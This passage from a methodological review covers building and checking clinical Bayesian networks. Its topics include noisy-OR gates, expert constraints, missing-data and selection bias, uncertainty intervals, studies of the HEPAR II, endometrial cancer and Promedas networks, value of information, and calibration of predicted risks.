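Here qⱼ is the probability that parent j fails to produce the event, and 1 − q₀ is the probability that the event occurs when no parent is present. A table for four yes-or-no parents needs 16 probabilities, but the gate needs only five. For ten parents, the table needs 1,024 and the gate needs 11.

Suppose the event occurs in 5% of patients with none of four risk factors, and each factor fails to produce it 80% of the time. The risk is then 24% with one factor, 39% with two, 51% with three and 61% with all four. In the 16-row table for the example cohort, the expected number of patients with all four factors was 0.8. The gate still estimates the risk for such patients, based almost entirely on patients with fewer factors.

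That estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. If the four factors reinforce one another and the true risk is 95%, the gate still returns something near 61%, and the cohort has hardly any patients who could reveal the error. A protective factor fits the formula only if the analyst recodes it so that its absence is the cause. *Structural learning of mixed noisy-OR Bayesian networks* (Vomlel, Kratochvíl and Kratochvíl, 2023) cites an analysis of existing networks built without such gates. The analysis found that a noisy-OR gate, or its extension to variables with more than two values, could approximate roughly half of the tables for nodes with parents.

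They therefore let the program choose between a gate and a full table for each node. A gate has a smaller BIC penalty because it has fewer parameters. With 500 patients and four parents, the penalty is about 16 for a gate and 50 for a full table, so the search can keep parents that it would otherwise drop. The method did substantially better than an ordinary search on complex simulated networks and about the same on simple ones. However, the simulated networks were made of noisy-OR gates, which is the most favourable case for the method.

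In *Learning Bayesian network parameters from small data sets*, Onisko (2001) tested noisy-OR gates on HEPAR II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders that allows a patient to have several disorders at once. The network's probabilities came from a small set of patient records in which many table rows had few cases or none, and Onisko used the gates to fill the tables. With the gates, the network's diagnostic accuracy was 6.7% better than that of the same kind of network with plain tables, and 14.3% better than that of a model that allowed only one disorder per patient. The 6.7% is the fair measure of what the gates contributed, because the other comparison also changes how the model represents disease.

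The abstract does not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Onisko and Druzdzel's later paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, describes HEPAR II as a network of 70 nodes, 121 arrows and 2,139 parameters, with a data set of 699 patients. The network chose the correct diagnosis from 11 classes for about 60% of these patients. At that level of accuracy, a relative gain of 6.7% would be about four percentage points, or about 26 more correct diagnoses among the 699 patients. The improvement is useful but modest, and it comes from a single disease area.

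### Constraints from experts and results from other studies

Experts who cannot put a number on a probability can often say which of two probabilities is larger. Feelders and van der Gaag use a small network for brain tumours to show why this helps. In an invented sample of 50 patients, 14 had a raised calcium level without a tumour, and 13 of them fell into a coma. Two had both raised calcium and a tumour, and one of them fell into a coma. For patients with raised calcium, the raw frequencies therefore put the risk of coma at 93% without a tumour and 50% with one, which no physician would accept.

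If an expert states that a tumour never lowers the risk of coma, the estimates must satisfy that constraint. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting estimates that do so by pooling the rows that violate it, which gives 14 of 16, or 87.5%, for both groups. This removes the absurd result but leaves the tumour with no effect. The expert can also require a minimum difference between the groups, though this means supplying a number, which the first constraint did not require. With a minimum of 10 percentage points, the estimates become 91% with a tumour and 81% without.

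The measured gain in accuracy was small. Feelders and van der Gaag drew repeated samples from two versions of the network and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and true probabilities (zero for a perfect match, and infinite if the network gives zero probability to something that can happen). For samples of 50 patients, the constraint reduced the average divergence from 0.13 to 0.11 in one version and from 0.13 to 0.12 in the other. The first result is weak evidence because the divergence was finite in only two of the 100 samples. In the other 98, at least one possible combination of findings had an estimated probability of zero, and the constraint did not fix this. Feelders and van der Gaag think the main benefit is that clinicians are more likely to accept the network, which seems right on this evidence.

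Zhou, Fenton and Neil (2014), in *Bayesian network approach to multinomial parameter learning using data and expert judgments*, report a much larger gain. Their experts compared the probabilities within a single row, for example by saying that one value of a variable is more likely than another. With 20 cases and a few such statements, their method was as accurate as a standard method with 320 cases. The network predicted software defects, though, and a similar saving in medicine would depend on how much the clinicians know that is not in the records.

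Published studies are another source of information, and they cover far more patients than one hospital can. But many relate the outcome to one factor at a time, while a table needs probabilities for combinations of factors. *Combining data and meta-analysis to build Bayesian networks for clinical decision support*, by Yet, Perkins and colleagues, describes a trauma network that combines pooled results of this kind with patient records and expert knowledge. The aim is to build a network of a given complexity from fewer patients, without leaving out complications that matter.

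A small calculation shows how a result for one factor can help with a row for two. Suppose that pooled studies put the risk at 30% for patients with finding A. In the hospital's cohort, 20% of patients with A also have finding B, and patients with A alone have a risk of 25%. The risk r for patients with both findings must then satisfy

0.30 = 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × r

which gives r = 50%, without using the outcomes of any patient who had both. Errors grow in the process, however. If the pooled figure should have been 28%, r would be 40%. And the calculation assumes that the published patients resemble the hospital's own, which they may not.

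Priors and constraints can come from clinicians, published studies or, more recently, language models. The analyst should always record which rows depend mainly on priors or constraints, because a later user cannot tell from the finished table.

### Whether rough probabilities are good enough

Even with all this help, many rows will be only roughly right. Pradhan and colleagues reported in 1996 that such errors hardly matter. As Onisko and Druzdzel describe it, Pradhan's team took a large diagnostic network, treated its probabilities as correct, added random noise to them, and recorded the average probability the network then gave to the true diagnosis. Even very large amounts of noise barely changed the average.

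Coupé and van der Gaag objected that the measure is an average, which can stay steady while the answers for individual patients change a great deal. Onisko and Druzdzel added that a doctor also needs to know the probabilities of the competing diagnoses, and that human errors are not random, since experts tend to give probabilities that are too extreme.

They ran their own experiments on HEPAR II and three smaller medical networks. They converted each probability to the base-10 logarithm of its odds, added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and converted it back. They then counted how often the most probable diagnosis was correct. Accuracy began to fall almost as soon as σ rose above zero, but the loss was minimal while σ stayed below about 0.2.

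A σ of 0.2 means that a probability of 10% typically becomes one between 6.6% and 15%. Sampling error in a row with a true probability of 10% is about that large when the row contains 50 patients, and about twice as large when it contains 13. In the 16-row table for the example cohort, only five rows have an expected count of 50 or more. If the HEPAR II results apply here, chance error in most of these rows is large enough to make a network perform worse. The comparison is rough because the experiment applied the same σ to every probability. In a fitted network, the rows with many patients are much more accurate than the others and also describe most of the patients.

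Errors that pulled probabilities towards the middle reduced accuracy fastest, followed by random noise, then errors that pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. However, the experiment checked only which diagnosis came first. Like the AUC, that measure cannot detect probabilities that are too extreme, so the result does not show that overconfident tables are fairly safe.

The most practical result came from rounding the probabilities in HEPAR II.

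| Probabilities rounded to the nearest | Accuracy with zeros left in | Accuracy with zeros replaced by a tiny value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest 0.1 halved the accuracy, and almost all of the loss came from small probabilities that had become zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a single zero can eliminate the correct diagnosis for good. Replacing the zeros with a value such as 0.001 nearly restored the original accuracy. (Onisko and Druzdzel say that rounding then barely affected performance. That is fair for the upper rows, but a fall from 59.5% to 47.9% is not negligible.)

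Raw frequencies often give an estimate of zero for events that can happen. If the true risk is 10%, a row with three patients has a 73% chance of containing no event, which makes its raw estimate zero. Almost any prior prevents zero estimates, and this is a better reason to use one than the improvement in any single estimate.

Both sides can be right, because how much an error matters depends on which probability is wrong and on what the doctor needs from the network. In the three-node network, a patient with the symptom and a positive test has a 73% probability of disease. If the test is positive in 75% or 85% of diseased patients instead of 80%, this probability changes only to 71% or 74%. If the test is positive in 5% or 15% of healthy patients instead of 10%, it changes to 84% or 64%. Analysts can vary the entries one at a time in this way, which is called sensitivity analysis, to learn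 where more data or a more careful expert estimate would be worthwhile.

### An interval on the answer

Sensitivity analysis changes one entry at a time, but in a fitted network all the entries are uncertain at once. Standard software replaces the distribution for each row with its mean and calculates a single answer. This discards the uncertainty, so a reader who sees 73% can't tell whether it is based on 50 patients or 50,000.

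*What to do when you don't have much data* (Singh, 2004) describes two ways to keep the uncertainty. The simpler is to draw a random value for every row from its Beta or Dirichlet distribution, calculate the answer with those values, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the answers form the interval. The other is to calculate how strongly the answer depends on each row, then add up every row's contribution to the answer's variance. This is faster for a large network but less exact.

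The second method is short enough to do by hand for the three-node network. It is easiest in log odds, where the separate contributions add.

| Source of uncertainty | Patients in the row | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| frequency of the disease | 500 | 0.022 |
| symptom, disease present | 50 | 0.013 |
| symptom, disease absent | 450 | 0.009 |
| positive test, disease present | 50 | 0.005 |
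| positive test, disease absent | 450 | 0.020 |
| total | | 0.069 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.069, or 0.26. The log odds of a 73% probability are 0.98, so the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 1.50, or 61% to 82% as probabilities. With 100 patients in the same proportions, it would run from roughly 46% to 89%. The row for positive tests in healthy patients adds one of the largest amounts to the variance even though it has 450 patients, because only 45 of them tested positive.

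Working on the log-odds scale keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. A normal distribution on the probability can extend beyond those limits, and it fits badly when the answer is near either one. Singh compared the normal distribution with a Beta distribution on 100 queries to the Alarm network, with table rows about as uncertain as estimates from 100 cases. The Beta distribution was compatible with the simulated answers for 96 of the queries, and the normal distribution for 58.

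These calculations assume the arrows are correct. In the version of the example with stronger inflammation, the table rows are the same, so the interval is still 61% to 82%, but the correct answer is 47%. An analyst can include some of the uncertainty about the arrows by relearning the diagram in each bootstrap resample, drawing new tables for it, and collecting the answers from all the resulting networks. This widens the interval where results differ between resamples, but it cannot correct for a narrow cohort.

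## Finding which patients and findings the records leave out

The interval around a network's estimate widens when there are few patients, but it doesn't reflect errors caused by patients who never entered the records or tests that nobody ordered. These gaps may make the probabilities wrong however large the cohort is. They usually have a reason, and an analyst who knows it can sometimes correct the tables.

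### Referral of the severe cases

In the earlier comparison of a specialist and a district hospital, only the frequency of the disease differed, but referral usually makes the mix of severe and mild cases differ too. Suppose the test detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. If three-quarters of the diseased patients at the specialist hospital are severe cases, the test is positive in 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80% of them, which is the figure in the network's table. If only a quarter of the diseased patients at the district hospital are severe cases, the test is positive in 60% of them.

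Lowering the disease frequency to 2% for the district hospital is therefore not enough. For a district patient with the symptom and a negative test, the adjusted network gives a risk of 1.3%, but the correct risk is 2.6% if the symptom is equally common in mild and severe cases. The analyst could add severity as a node, but the example cohort contains only about 12 mild cases from which to estimate the probabilities for mild disease.

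### Outcomes confirmed in only some patients

Suppose only a biopsy can confirm the disease. In the example cohort, doctors biopsy all 85 patients with a positive test but only 83 of the 415 with a negative test. If those 83 are typical of all patients with a negative test, two of the 83 have the disease. The analyst then fits the network to the 168 patients who had a biopsy.

| Probability | All 500 patients | 168 patients with a biopsy |
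|---|---|---|
| Disease | 10% | 25% |
| Positive test, disease present | 80% | 95% |
| Positive test, disease absent | 10% | 36% |
| Disease, given the symptom and a positive test | 73% | 73% |
| Disease, given the symptom and no test result | 25% | 50% |

Both of the test's probabilities are wrong, but the network still gives the correct risk for a patient with the symptom and a positive test. This is because doctors chose whom to biopsy from the test result alone, so the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same result. When the test result is unknown, the network estimates twice the true risk. Checking the network on other biopsied patients would not reveal this error, because half of those with the symptom do have the disease, as the network predicts.

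Counting each biopsied patient with a negative test five times restores the correct tables. The correction fails if the doctors also used information missing from the records to decide whom to biopsy. Suppose they biopsied the patients who looked most ill, and so found six of the ten diseased patients with negative tests instead of two. The same weighting would turn six into 30, and the test would appear to detect 40 of 70 cases, or 57%.

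The spread of endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) to the lymph nodes is one such outcome. Surgeons check for it by removing nodes, but Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) report in *Risk Assessment of Lymph Node Metastases in Endometrial Cancer Patients* that there is no consensus on which patients benefit from the procedure. They also report that about half of the metastases occur in patients at low or intermediate risk, so it would be unsafe to assume that patients who kept their nodes had no metastases.

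### A false link created by admission

Selection can also create an association between two unrelated conditions. Suppose conditions A and B each affect 10% of a population of 1,000 people, independently of each other. Ten people have both, 90 have only A, 90 have only B, and 810 have neither. A hospital admits everyone with at least one of the conditions and 90 of the 810 people with neither.

Among the 280 inpatients, 10 of the 100 with A also have B, compared with 90 of the 180 without A. Having A seems to protect strongly against B, although it makes no difference in the population. A structure search on these inpatients would link the two conditions, because adding an arrow between them improves the log-likelihood by 25.2, which is more than the penalty of 2.8. A larger sample of inpatients would make this false link look more certain.

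Admission is a collider here, meaning a node with arrows coming in from two others. Two causes that are otherwise independent become dependent among patients who have the same value of the collider, or of anything it affects. The learned network is correct for this hospital's inpatients, but a general practitioner who used it would wrongly lower the probability of B from 36% (100 of the 280 inpatients) to 10% on learning that a patient has A. For the practitioner's patients, the probability should be 10% whether or not they have A.

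### Why a value is missing

Even the patients in the cohort rarely have complete records. Following Donald Rubin, statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on anything about the patient. They are missing at random (MAR) if that chance depends only on recorded values. Otherwise they are missing not at random (MNAR), for instance when the chance depends on the missing value itself.

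In the example cohort, 85 of the 500 patients (17%) would test positive if everyone had the test. The next table shows what an analyst would estimate from incomplete results. The last column corrects for the symptom, which in the second and third rows means counting each tested patient without the symptom as four patients.

| Who had the test | Tests | Positive | Raw estimate | Corrected estimate |
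|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone, but the laboratory lost 300 samples by accident (MCAR) | 200 | 34 | 17% | 17% |
| all 120 patients with the symptom and a random quarter of the rest (MAR) | 215 | 46 | 21% | 17% |
| all 120 patients with the symptom and the quarter of the rest who looked most ill (MNAR) | 215 | 59 | 27% | 27% |

An analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether the second or the third row applies. Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Missing Data on Causal Discovery* that nobody can test the MAR assumption without knowing how the gaps arose. They consider MNAR common in clinical records, because doctors skip tests due to cost, the burden on the patient, or the patient's condition.

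In *An experimental comparison of methods for handling incomplete data*, Oniśko, Druzdzel and Wasyluk (2002) counted 7,792 missing values, 15.9% of all entries, in the 699 records behind HEPAR II, the liver network. Every record was incomplete, so discarding incomplete records would have left no data. The staff maintained the database carefully, and values were missing mainly because doctors did not order all of the more than 40 laboratory tests for every patient.

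### Filling the gaps when fitting a network

Expectation-maximisation (EM) fills gaps with probabilities calculated from the network. It starts with guessed probability tables. For each gap, it uses the tables and the patient's recorded findings to calculate the probability of every possible value, and adds these probabilities to the counts as fractions of a patient. It then recalculates the tables from the counts and repeats both steps until the tables stop changing. Between rounds, structural EM also searches for better arrows in the network.

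Suppose 30 of the 50 patients with the disease had the test, and 24 of them tested positive. A starting guess of 50% adds 10 positives from the 20 untested patients, so the new estimate is 34 of 50, or 68%. The next two rounds give 75% and 78%, and the estimate settles at 80%.

EM's estimate of 80% matches the rate among the tested patients, 24 of 30. EM relies on the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption that untested patients resemble tested patients with the same recorded findings. If doctors had skipped the test in mild cases, and only 8 of the 20 untested patients would have tested positive, the correct figure would be 32 of 50, or 64%, but EM would still give 80%.

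Multiple imputation draws a random value for each gap from its estimated probabilities, which gives one complete data set. The analyst makes m such data sets, fits the network to each, and averages the results. The variance of an averaged estimate is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within the data sets and B is the variance between them. For the 50 diseased patients, W is about 0.0032 and B about 0.0021, so 20 data sets give a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. An analyst who filled each gap only once would report 5.7 points, as if all 50 had taken the test.

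Standard multiple imputation also assumes MAR, and it needs a suitable model for drawing the missing values. If that model leaves out the disease, the imputed test results will be unrelated to it, which will weaken the relation between test results and disease in the completed data.

Without assumptions about the missing values, we can conclude from the records only that between 24 and 44 of the 50 patients (48% to 88%) would have tested positive. The probability of disease for a patient with the symptom and a positive test is then between 62% and 75%. Calculating these limits is a simple way to see whether the missing values matter.

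Sometimes part of a value is missing. *Analyzing Coarsened and Missing Data by Imputation Methods* (2025) uses data from four groups of endometrial cancer patients. Tumour invasion of the lymph or blood vessels can be recorded as slight or substantial, but for 410 of the 2,071 patients the records state only that invasion was present. Of these 410 patients, 389 come from one trial, PORTEC-3, which never recorded the degree. Any method for estimating the missing degrees must therefore use proportions from outside the trial. In the other three groups, invasion was substantial in 27%, 42% and 51% of patients with a recorded degree. Depending on which group the PORTEC-3 patients resemble, between 107 and 200 of the 389 had substantial invasion.

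### Missing values in endometrial cancer networks

Zanga and colleagues have studied how such gaps affect the arrows a program learns. Their two 2023 studies use data from 763 women treated at ten European hospitals. Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues (2020) had assembled this cohort to build the network described in *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model*. That network's data were also incomplete, so the same questions apply to it.

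In the risk-assessment study, Zanga and colleagues ran structural EM on bootstrap samples and added the hospital as a node. The program drew arrows from the hospital to p53, a tumour suppressor gene, and to the grade of the tumour after surgery, though a hospital cannot cause either. The researchers suspect that p53 values were missing not at random and that the hospitals saw different mixes of tumour grades. Adding a hospital node is an easy check. An implausible arrow from it suggests that the hospitals differ in their patients or in what they record, but does not show which.

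The resulting network had an AUC of 0.883 for lymph node metastases, with a 95% interval from 0.775 to 0.991. The AUC is probably too high, because the team used the same 30% of patients to choose the program's settings and to calculate the AUC. The cohort was too small to split again.

In the missing-data study, Zanga and colleagues compared this MAR-based method with one that allows some kinds of MNAR. The second method finds variables that predict whether a value is missing, then gives more weight to the kinds of patients under-represented among the known values. The diagrams produced by the two methods differed on metastases.

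| Relation in the learned diagram | Assuming MAR | Allowing MNAR |
|---|---|---|
| p53 and the blood marker CA125 add information once the grade after surgery is known | no | yes |
| Radiotherapy and metastases are related | yes | no |
| The hospital and metastases are related | yes | no |
| Chemotherapy is a direct cause of metastases | yes | yes |

The second diagram agrees better with clinical knowledge, because doctors use both markers to assess the risk of metastases and radiotherapy treats only the area around the womb. It also fitted the data better, including data held back from the search, and the team concluded that the values were probably missing not at random. The diagrams show that the assumption about why values are missing matters, but the better fit is weaker evidence about the actual reason, since the two methods also differ in how they use incomplete records.

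The method also cannot correct for the gaps left when doctors skip a test because they rightly expect a normal result, for reasons that are not in the records. *Federated causal discovery with missing data in a multicentric study* (Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as searching for the reasons for a gap among all the other variables, without including the missing value itself.

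In both diagrams, the arrow from chemotherapy to metastases more plausibly runs the other way, because these women had surgery first and finding metastases helps doctors choose the treatment that follows. Zanga and colleagues take the arrow to mean that chemotherapy affects the likelihood of metastases, which is why doctors prescribe it. A prediction made before surgery could not use chemotherapy in any case, because nobody has decided on it yet.

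The 2025 study extended the work to 19 clinics and allowed the reasons for missing values to differ between clinics. *Federated causal discovery in medicine*, a review, attributes these differences to local workflows, referral patterns and documentation. Privacy rules prevented the clinics from pooling their records, so each calculated scores on its own data and sent the scores to a central server.

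In simulations, this method usually recovered the true arrows better than pooling all the data and assuming one pattern of missing values. Accuracy was still low, with F1 scores of about 0.25 at best. The best program in the comparison by Constantinou and colleagues reached 0.73 on one of the same networks with 1,000 cases, though under different conditions. On the real records, one clinic's data produced a diagram that connected all but one of the variables, while another's produced separate pieces, with survival disconnected from the rest. Zanga and colleagues leave a full clinician review of the causal claims to future work.

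### When nobody ordered the test

Missing findings also matter when a doctor uses the finished network. A network sums over the possible values of every unknown finding, so it always returns a probability. The three-node network returns 10% even when no findings are entered.

In the example cohort, 120 patients have the symptom, and 30 of them have the disease. If 60 of the 120 did not have the test, the network gives each of those 60 a risk of 25%. Whether that estimate is right depends on why they did not have the test.

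| Reason for no test | Untested, with the disease | Untested, without the disease | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| the laboratory was closed | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| the patient looked well to the doctor | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| the patient was too ill for the test | 24 | 36 | 40% |

The network is right if the decision to test depended only on chance or on findings the doctor entered. In the second and third rows, the doctor reacted to something the network has no node for.

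One remedy is to add a node for whether the doctor ordered the test. In the second row, doctors ordered it for 24 of the 30 diseased patients and 36 of the 90 healthy ones, which gives probabilities of 80% and 40%. For an untested patient with the symptom, multiplying gives 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.012 for disease and 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.108 for no disease, so the risk is 10%, which is correct. The node also changes the estimates for tested patients. After a positive result, the risk is 84% instead of 73%, because the doctor's suspicion also counts as evidence.

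However, the new table describes the habits of doctors at one hospital. At a hospital that does not offer the test, the network would estimate a 10% risk for every patient with the symptom, when the true risk is 25%. The same error would occur at the original hospital if a new guideline changed who gets the test.

Oniśko and colleagues tested a similar idea on HEPAR II. They filled the gaps in the records in eight ways, relearned the model's probability tables each time, and measured how often the most probable diagnosis was correct. The two methods that assume a gap is informative scored highest, with 57% for treating a missing value as normal and 54% for treating "missing" as its own value. The other six, which included copying values from similar patients and drawing them at random, scored 49% to 52%.

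The paper calls the differences minimal, although the gap of eight percentage points between the best and worst methods amounts to about 56 of the 699 patients. The result supports treating gaps in these records as informative, but it comes from one clinic, where ordering habits were presumably the same for the patients used to fit the network and those used to test it. The comparison did not include EM or multiple imputation.

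### Promedas and emergency care

Promedas, a Dutch network, has to suggest diagnoses in emergency departments from few findings. *Loop corrections for approximate inference* (2006) describes a version with about 2,000 diagnoses and 1,000 possible findings. A doctor enters only some of the findings for each patient, and Promedas, which uses noisy-OR gates, sums over the possible values of the rest.

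The evidence on PROMEDAS's accuracy is weak. *PROMEDAS*, a master's thesis (Hennekam, 2025), reports that an earlier version of the system placed the correct diagnosis among its top three in 22 of 37 cases (59%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 74%. Nobody could trace where the cases came from, some contained contradictory findings, and the developers had used the same cases to improve the network.

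Hennekam had no access to real patient records and used Microsoft Copilot, a language model, to write 512 fictitious cases with about 37 usable findings each. The cases lacked the routine questions about each organ system that doctors use to rule out symptoms, so negative findings are probably too rare. Hennekam accepts that only real patient data can show what Promedas can do. Neither set of cases can show how well Promedas works when a doctor has entered only a few findings.

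Real records would include wrong diagnoses. Hennekam cites a review that puts their rate in emergency departments at 5.7%. A network that matched every recorded diagnosis would reproduce those errors.

One of Hennekam's examples shows how doctors' choices about whom to test can distort a probability table. Only about 7% of the fictitious patients with sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat) had a blood culture, and nearly all of those tested positive. The doctors would have ordered the culture because they suspected an infection. A table filled from the tested patients would put the probability of a positive culture near 100% for patients with sinus tachycardia. If the untested patients would all have tested negative, the correct figure is about 7%.

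Free-text notes create a different gap, because a doctor may notice a symptom without writing it down clearly. Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, combine a network with a program that reads the notes. In their example, the program is 80% confident that a finding is present, while the network puts its probability at 30% from the coded data. Treating the program's confidence as uncertain evidence gives

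(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

Adding a node that weighs the two sources against each other improved calibration, especially when information was missing from the notes. The test favoured the method, because the 10,000 patients were simulated from a network whose structure the team knew.

### Choosing the next test

Hennekam suggests that Promedas could also recommend tests to separate plausible diagnoses. The standard way to do this is to calculate each test's value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from knowing the result:

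value = Σ P(result) × (benefit of the best action given that result) − (benefit of the best action now)

Suppose a patient has the symptom and a 25% risk of disease, and a surgeon is deciding whether to operate. The surgeon can order the usual test or a scan. The scan is positive in 60% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones. The values in the table are per 100 such patients, and one unit is the harm of one unnecessary operation.

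| | Test | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after a positive result | 73% | 80% |
| Risk after a negative result | 7% | 12% |
| Value if the surgeon operates above 10% | 22.5 | 0 |
| Value if the surgeon operates above 40% | 22.5 | 19 |

A surgeon with a 10% threshold would operate on all 100 patients without further information. With the test, the surgeon would avoid 67.5 unnecessary operations but miss 5 patients with the disease. At this threshold a missed case counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 67.5 − 45 = 22.5 unnecessary operations. The test is worth ordering if its costs and risks are smaller than that gain. A positive scan raises the estimated risk of disease more than a positive test does, but the scan has no value for this surgeon, who would operate even after a negative result. A positive scan would change the decision of a surgeon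 with a 40% threshold.

A test's calculated value depends on the patient's risk before the test. If a patient wasn't tested because a doctor thought they looked well, their true risk may be 10% instead of 25%. For the surgeon with the 10% threshold, the test is then worth 63 units instead of 22.5, because at that risk the decision could go either way. Comparing tests one at a time can also miss pairs that are useful only together.

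### Questions for an assessor

To check which patients were included, an assessor should ask how many eligible patients the hospitals saw, how many of them are in the cohort, and why the others were left out. The assessor should also compare how severe the disease was in the cohort with how severe it is where doctors will use the model. If the diagram links two conditions that each lead to admission, the assessor should check whether the link also appears in patients from outside the hospital.

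The assessor needs to know which patients had the procedure that confirms the outcome, who chose them, and what the researchers assumed about everyone else. Assuming that unconfirmed patients are healthy can be misleading. In the biopsy example, that assumption would put the test's detection rate at 95% instead of 80%.

The researchers should report what share of each variable's values is missing at each hospital, and clinicians there should explain why they skip each test. The assessor should find out how much the network's answers change if the missing values differ from the recorded ones, and whether the network treats a test that nobody ordered as unknown, as normal or as evidence in itself. The assessor should also check whether the researchers tested the network on patients with as few findings as doctors will have when they use it.

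## Measuring calibration and overconfidence

A network is overconfident when its predicted probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies are. Analysts detect this by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of patients whose records were not used to fit it. They can compare a single average or a whole curve, but more detailed comparisons need more patients.

### Intercept, slope and curve

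Calibration in the large compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. A network that predicts 13% on average in a group where 10% had the event overestimates risk overall. The check is useful only in new patients, because the two figures normally agree in the patients used to fit the model.

The regression that gives the calibration slope, run in the new patients, also gives an intercept:

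log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

Here b is the slope and a is the intercept, which is 0 in a well-calibrated model. Suppose that a is 0 and b is 0.6. A predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4 and log odds of 1.386. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.832, which corresponds to odds of 2.3 and an actual risk of 70%.

| Predicted risk | Actual risk with slope 0.6 and intercept 0 |
|---|---|
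| 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 85% |

In a group like the example cohort, where most risks are low, this model would predict too few events overall even though a is 0. Analysts therefore usually report the intercept from a second regression that holds b at 1. This intercept measures calibration in the large, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high.

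A slope below 1 is the usual sign of overfitting. Suppose a table has many rows of ten patients each, and the true risk is 10% in every row. By chance, about 35% of the rows contain no event and about 7% contain three or more. A network that uses the raw frequencies predicts a risk of 0% in the rows with no event and at least 30% in the rows with three or more. These predictions fit the cohort perfectly because they are copied from it. Every new patient has a 10% risk whatever the network predicts, so the slope among new patients is 0. In most real tables, the rows differ partly in true risk and partly by chance, so the slope falls between 0 and 1.

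Poor calibration can have causes other than overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In 4,888 patients from Innsbruck, the model had a calibration slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04, so its predicted risks were too spread out and too high. Overfitting can hardly explain all of this, because the development data included about 1,760 patients with the disease. The Innsbruck patients, or the way doctors there measured the predictors, probably differed from those in the development data.

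A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk, and a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The curve can show errors that the intercept and slope miss, since a model may overestimate some risks and underestimate others while both numbers stay close to their targets. The slope alone is even less informative, because a model that predicts three times the true odds for every patient has a slope of exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the popular Hosmer-Lemeshow test, whose p-value does not show the kind or size of the error and which often misses real errors in small samples.

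### How many events a validation set needs

A common rule is to use at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, arrived at similar numbers by resampling a large data set.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show why such rules are only a starting point. They took a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with COVID-19, assumed that it was perfectly calibrated, and simulated validation studies of different sizes. With 100 patients and about 43 events, the curves were almost useless. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from 0% to about 30%. Larger studies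 gave these results:

| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves over most of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

Riley and colleagues recommend 949 patients for this model, enough to give the calibration slope a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide. The required number depends on how common the event is and how widely the predicted risks vary. For a model with an AUC of 0.75 and a 10% event rate, as in the example cohort, the same calculation gives about 2,600 patients and 260 events.

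The example cohort has 500 patients and 50 events. If the specialist hospital set aside 150 patients for validation, they would have about 15 events, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily show a calibration slope anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Neither a measured slope of 0.6 nor one of 1 would therefore show whether the model is overconfident. Resampling the whole cohort estimates overfitting better at this size, though it cannot replace testing on new patients.

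### Table rows filled from a handful of patients

Rows with few patients are one of the two main sources of overconfidence in a network. Suppose that half the rows of a large table have a true risk of 5% and the other half 15%, and that each row contains n patients. The true risks have a variance of 0.0025, and chance adds 0.0875 / n on average. The calibration slope equals the share of the total variance that is real:

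slope = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0875 / n) = n / (n + 35)

This slope uses probabilities instead of log odds because a predicted risk of 0% has no finite log odds. A prior equivalent to m patients and centred on the average risk of 10% changes the slope to (n + m) / (n + 35).

| Patients per row | Slope with raw frequencies | Slope with a prior worth 10 patients | Slope with a prior worth 35 patients |
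|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1 |

The more the true risks differ between rows, the less weight the prior should get. An analyst has to estimate those differences from the same sparse table or take them from earlier studies, so the exact correction in the last column is rarely available.

### Findings that repeat each other

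The other main source of overconfidence is double counting. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. A finding present in 50% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it has a likelihood ratio of 5. If findings are independent within each group, each one multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio.

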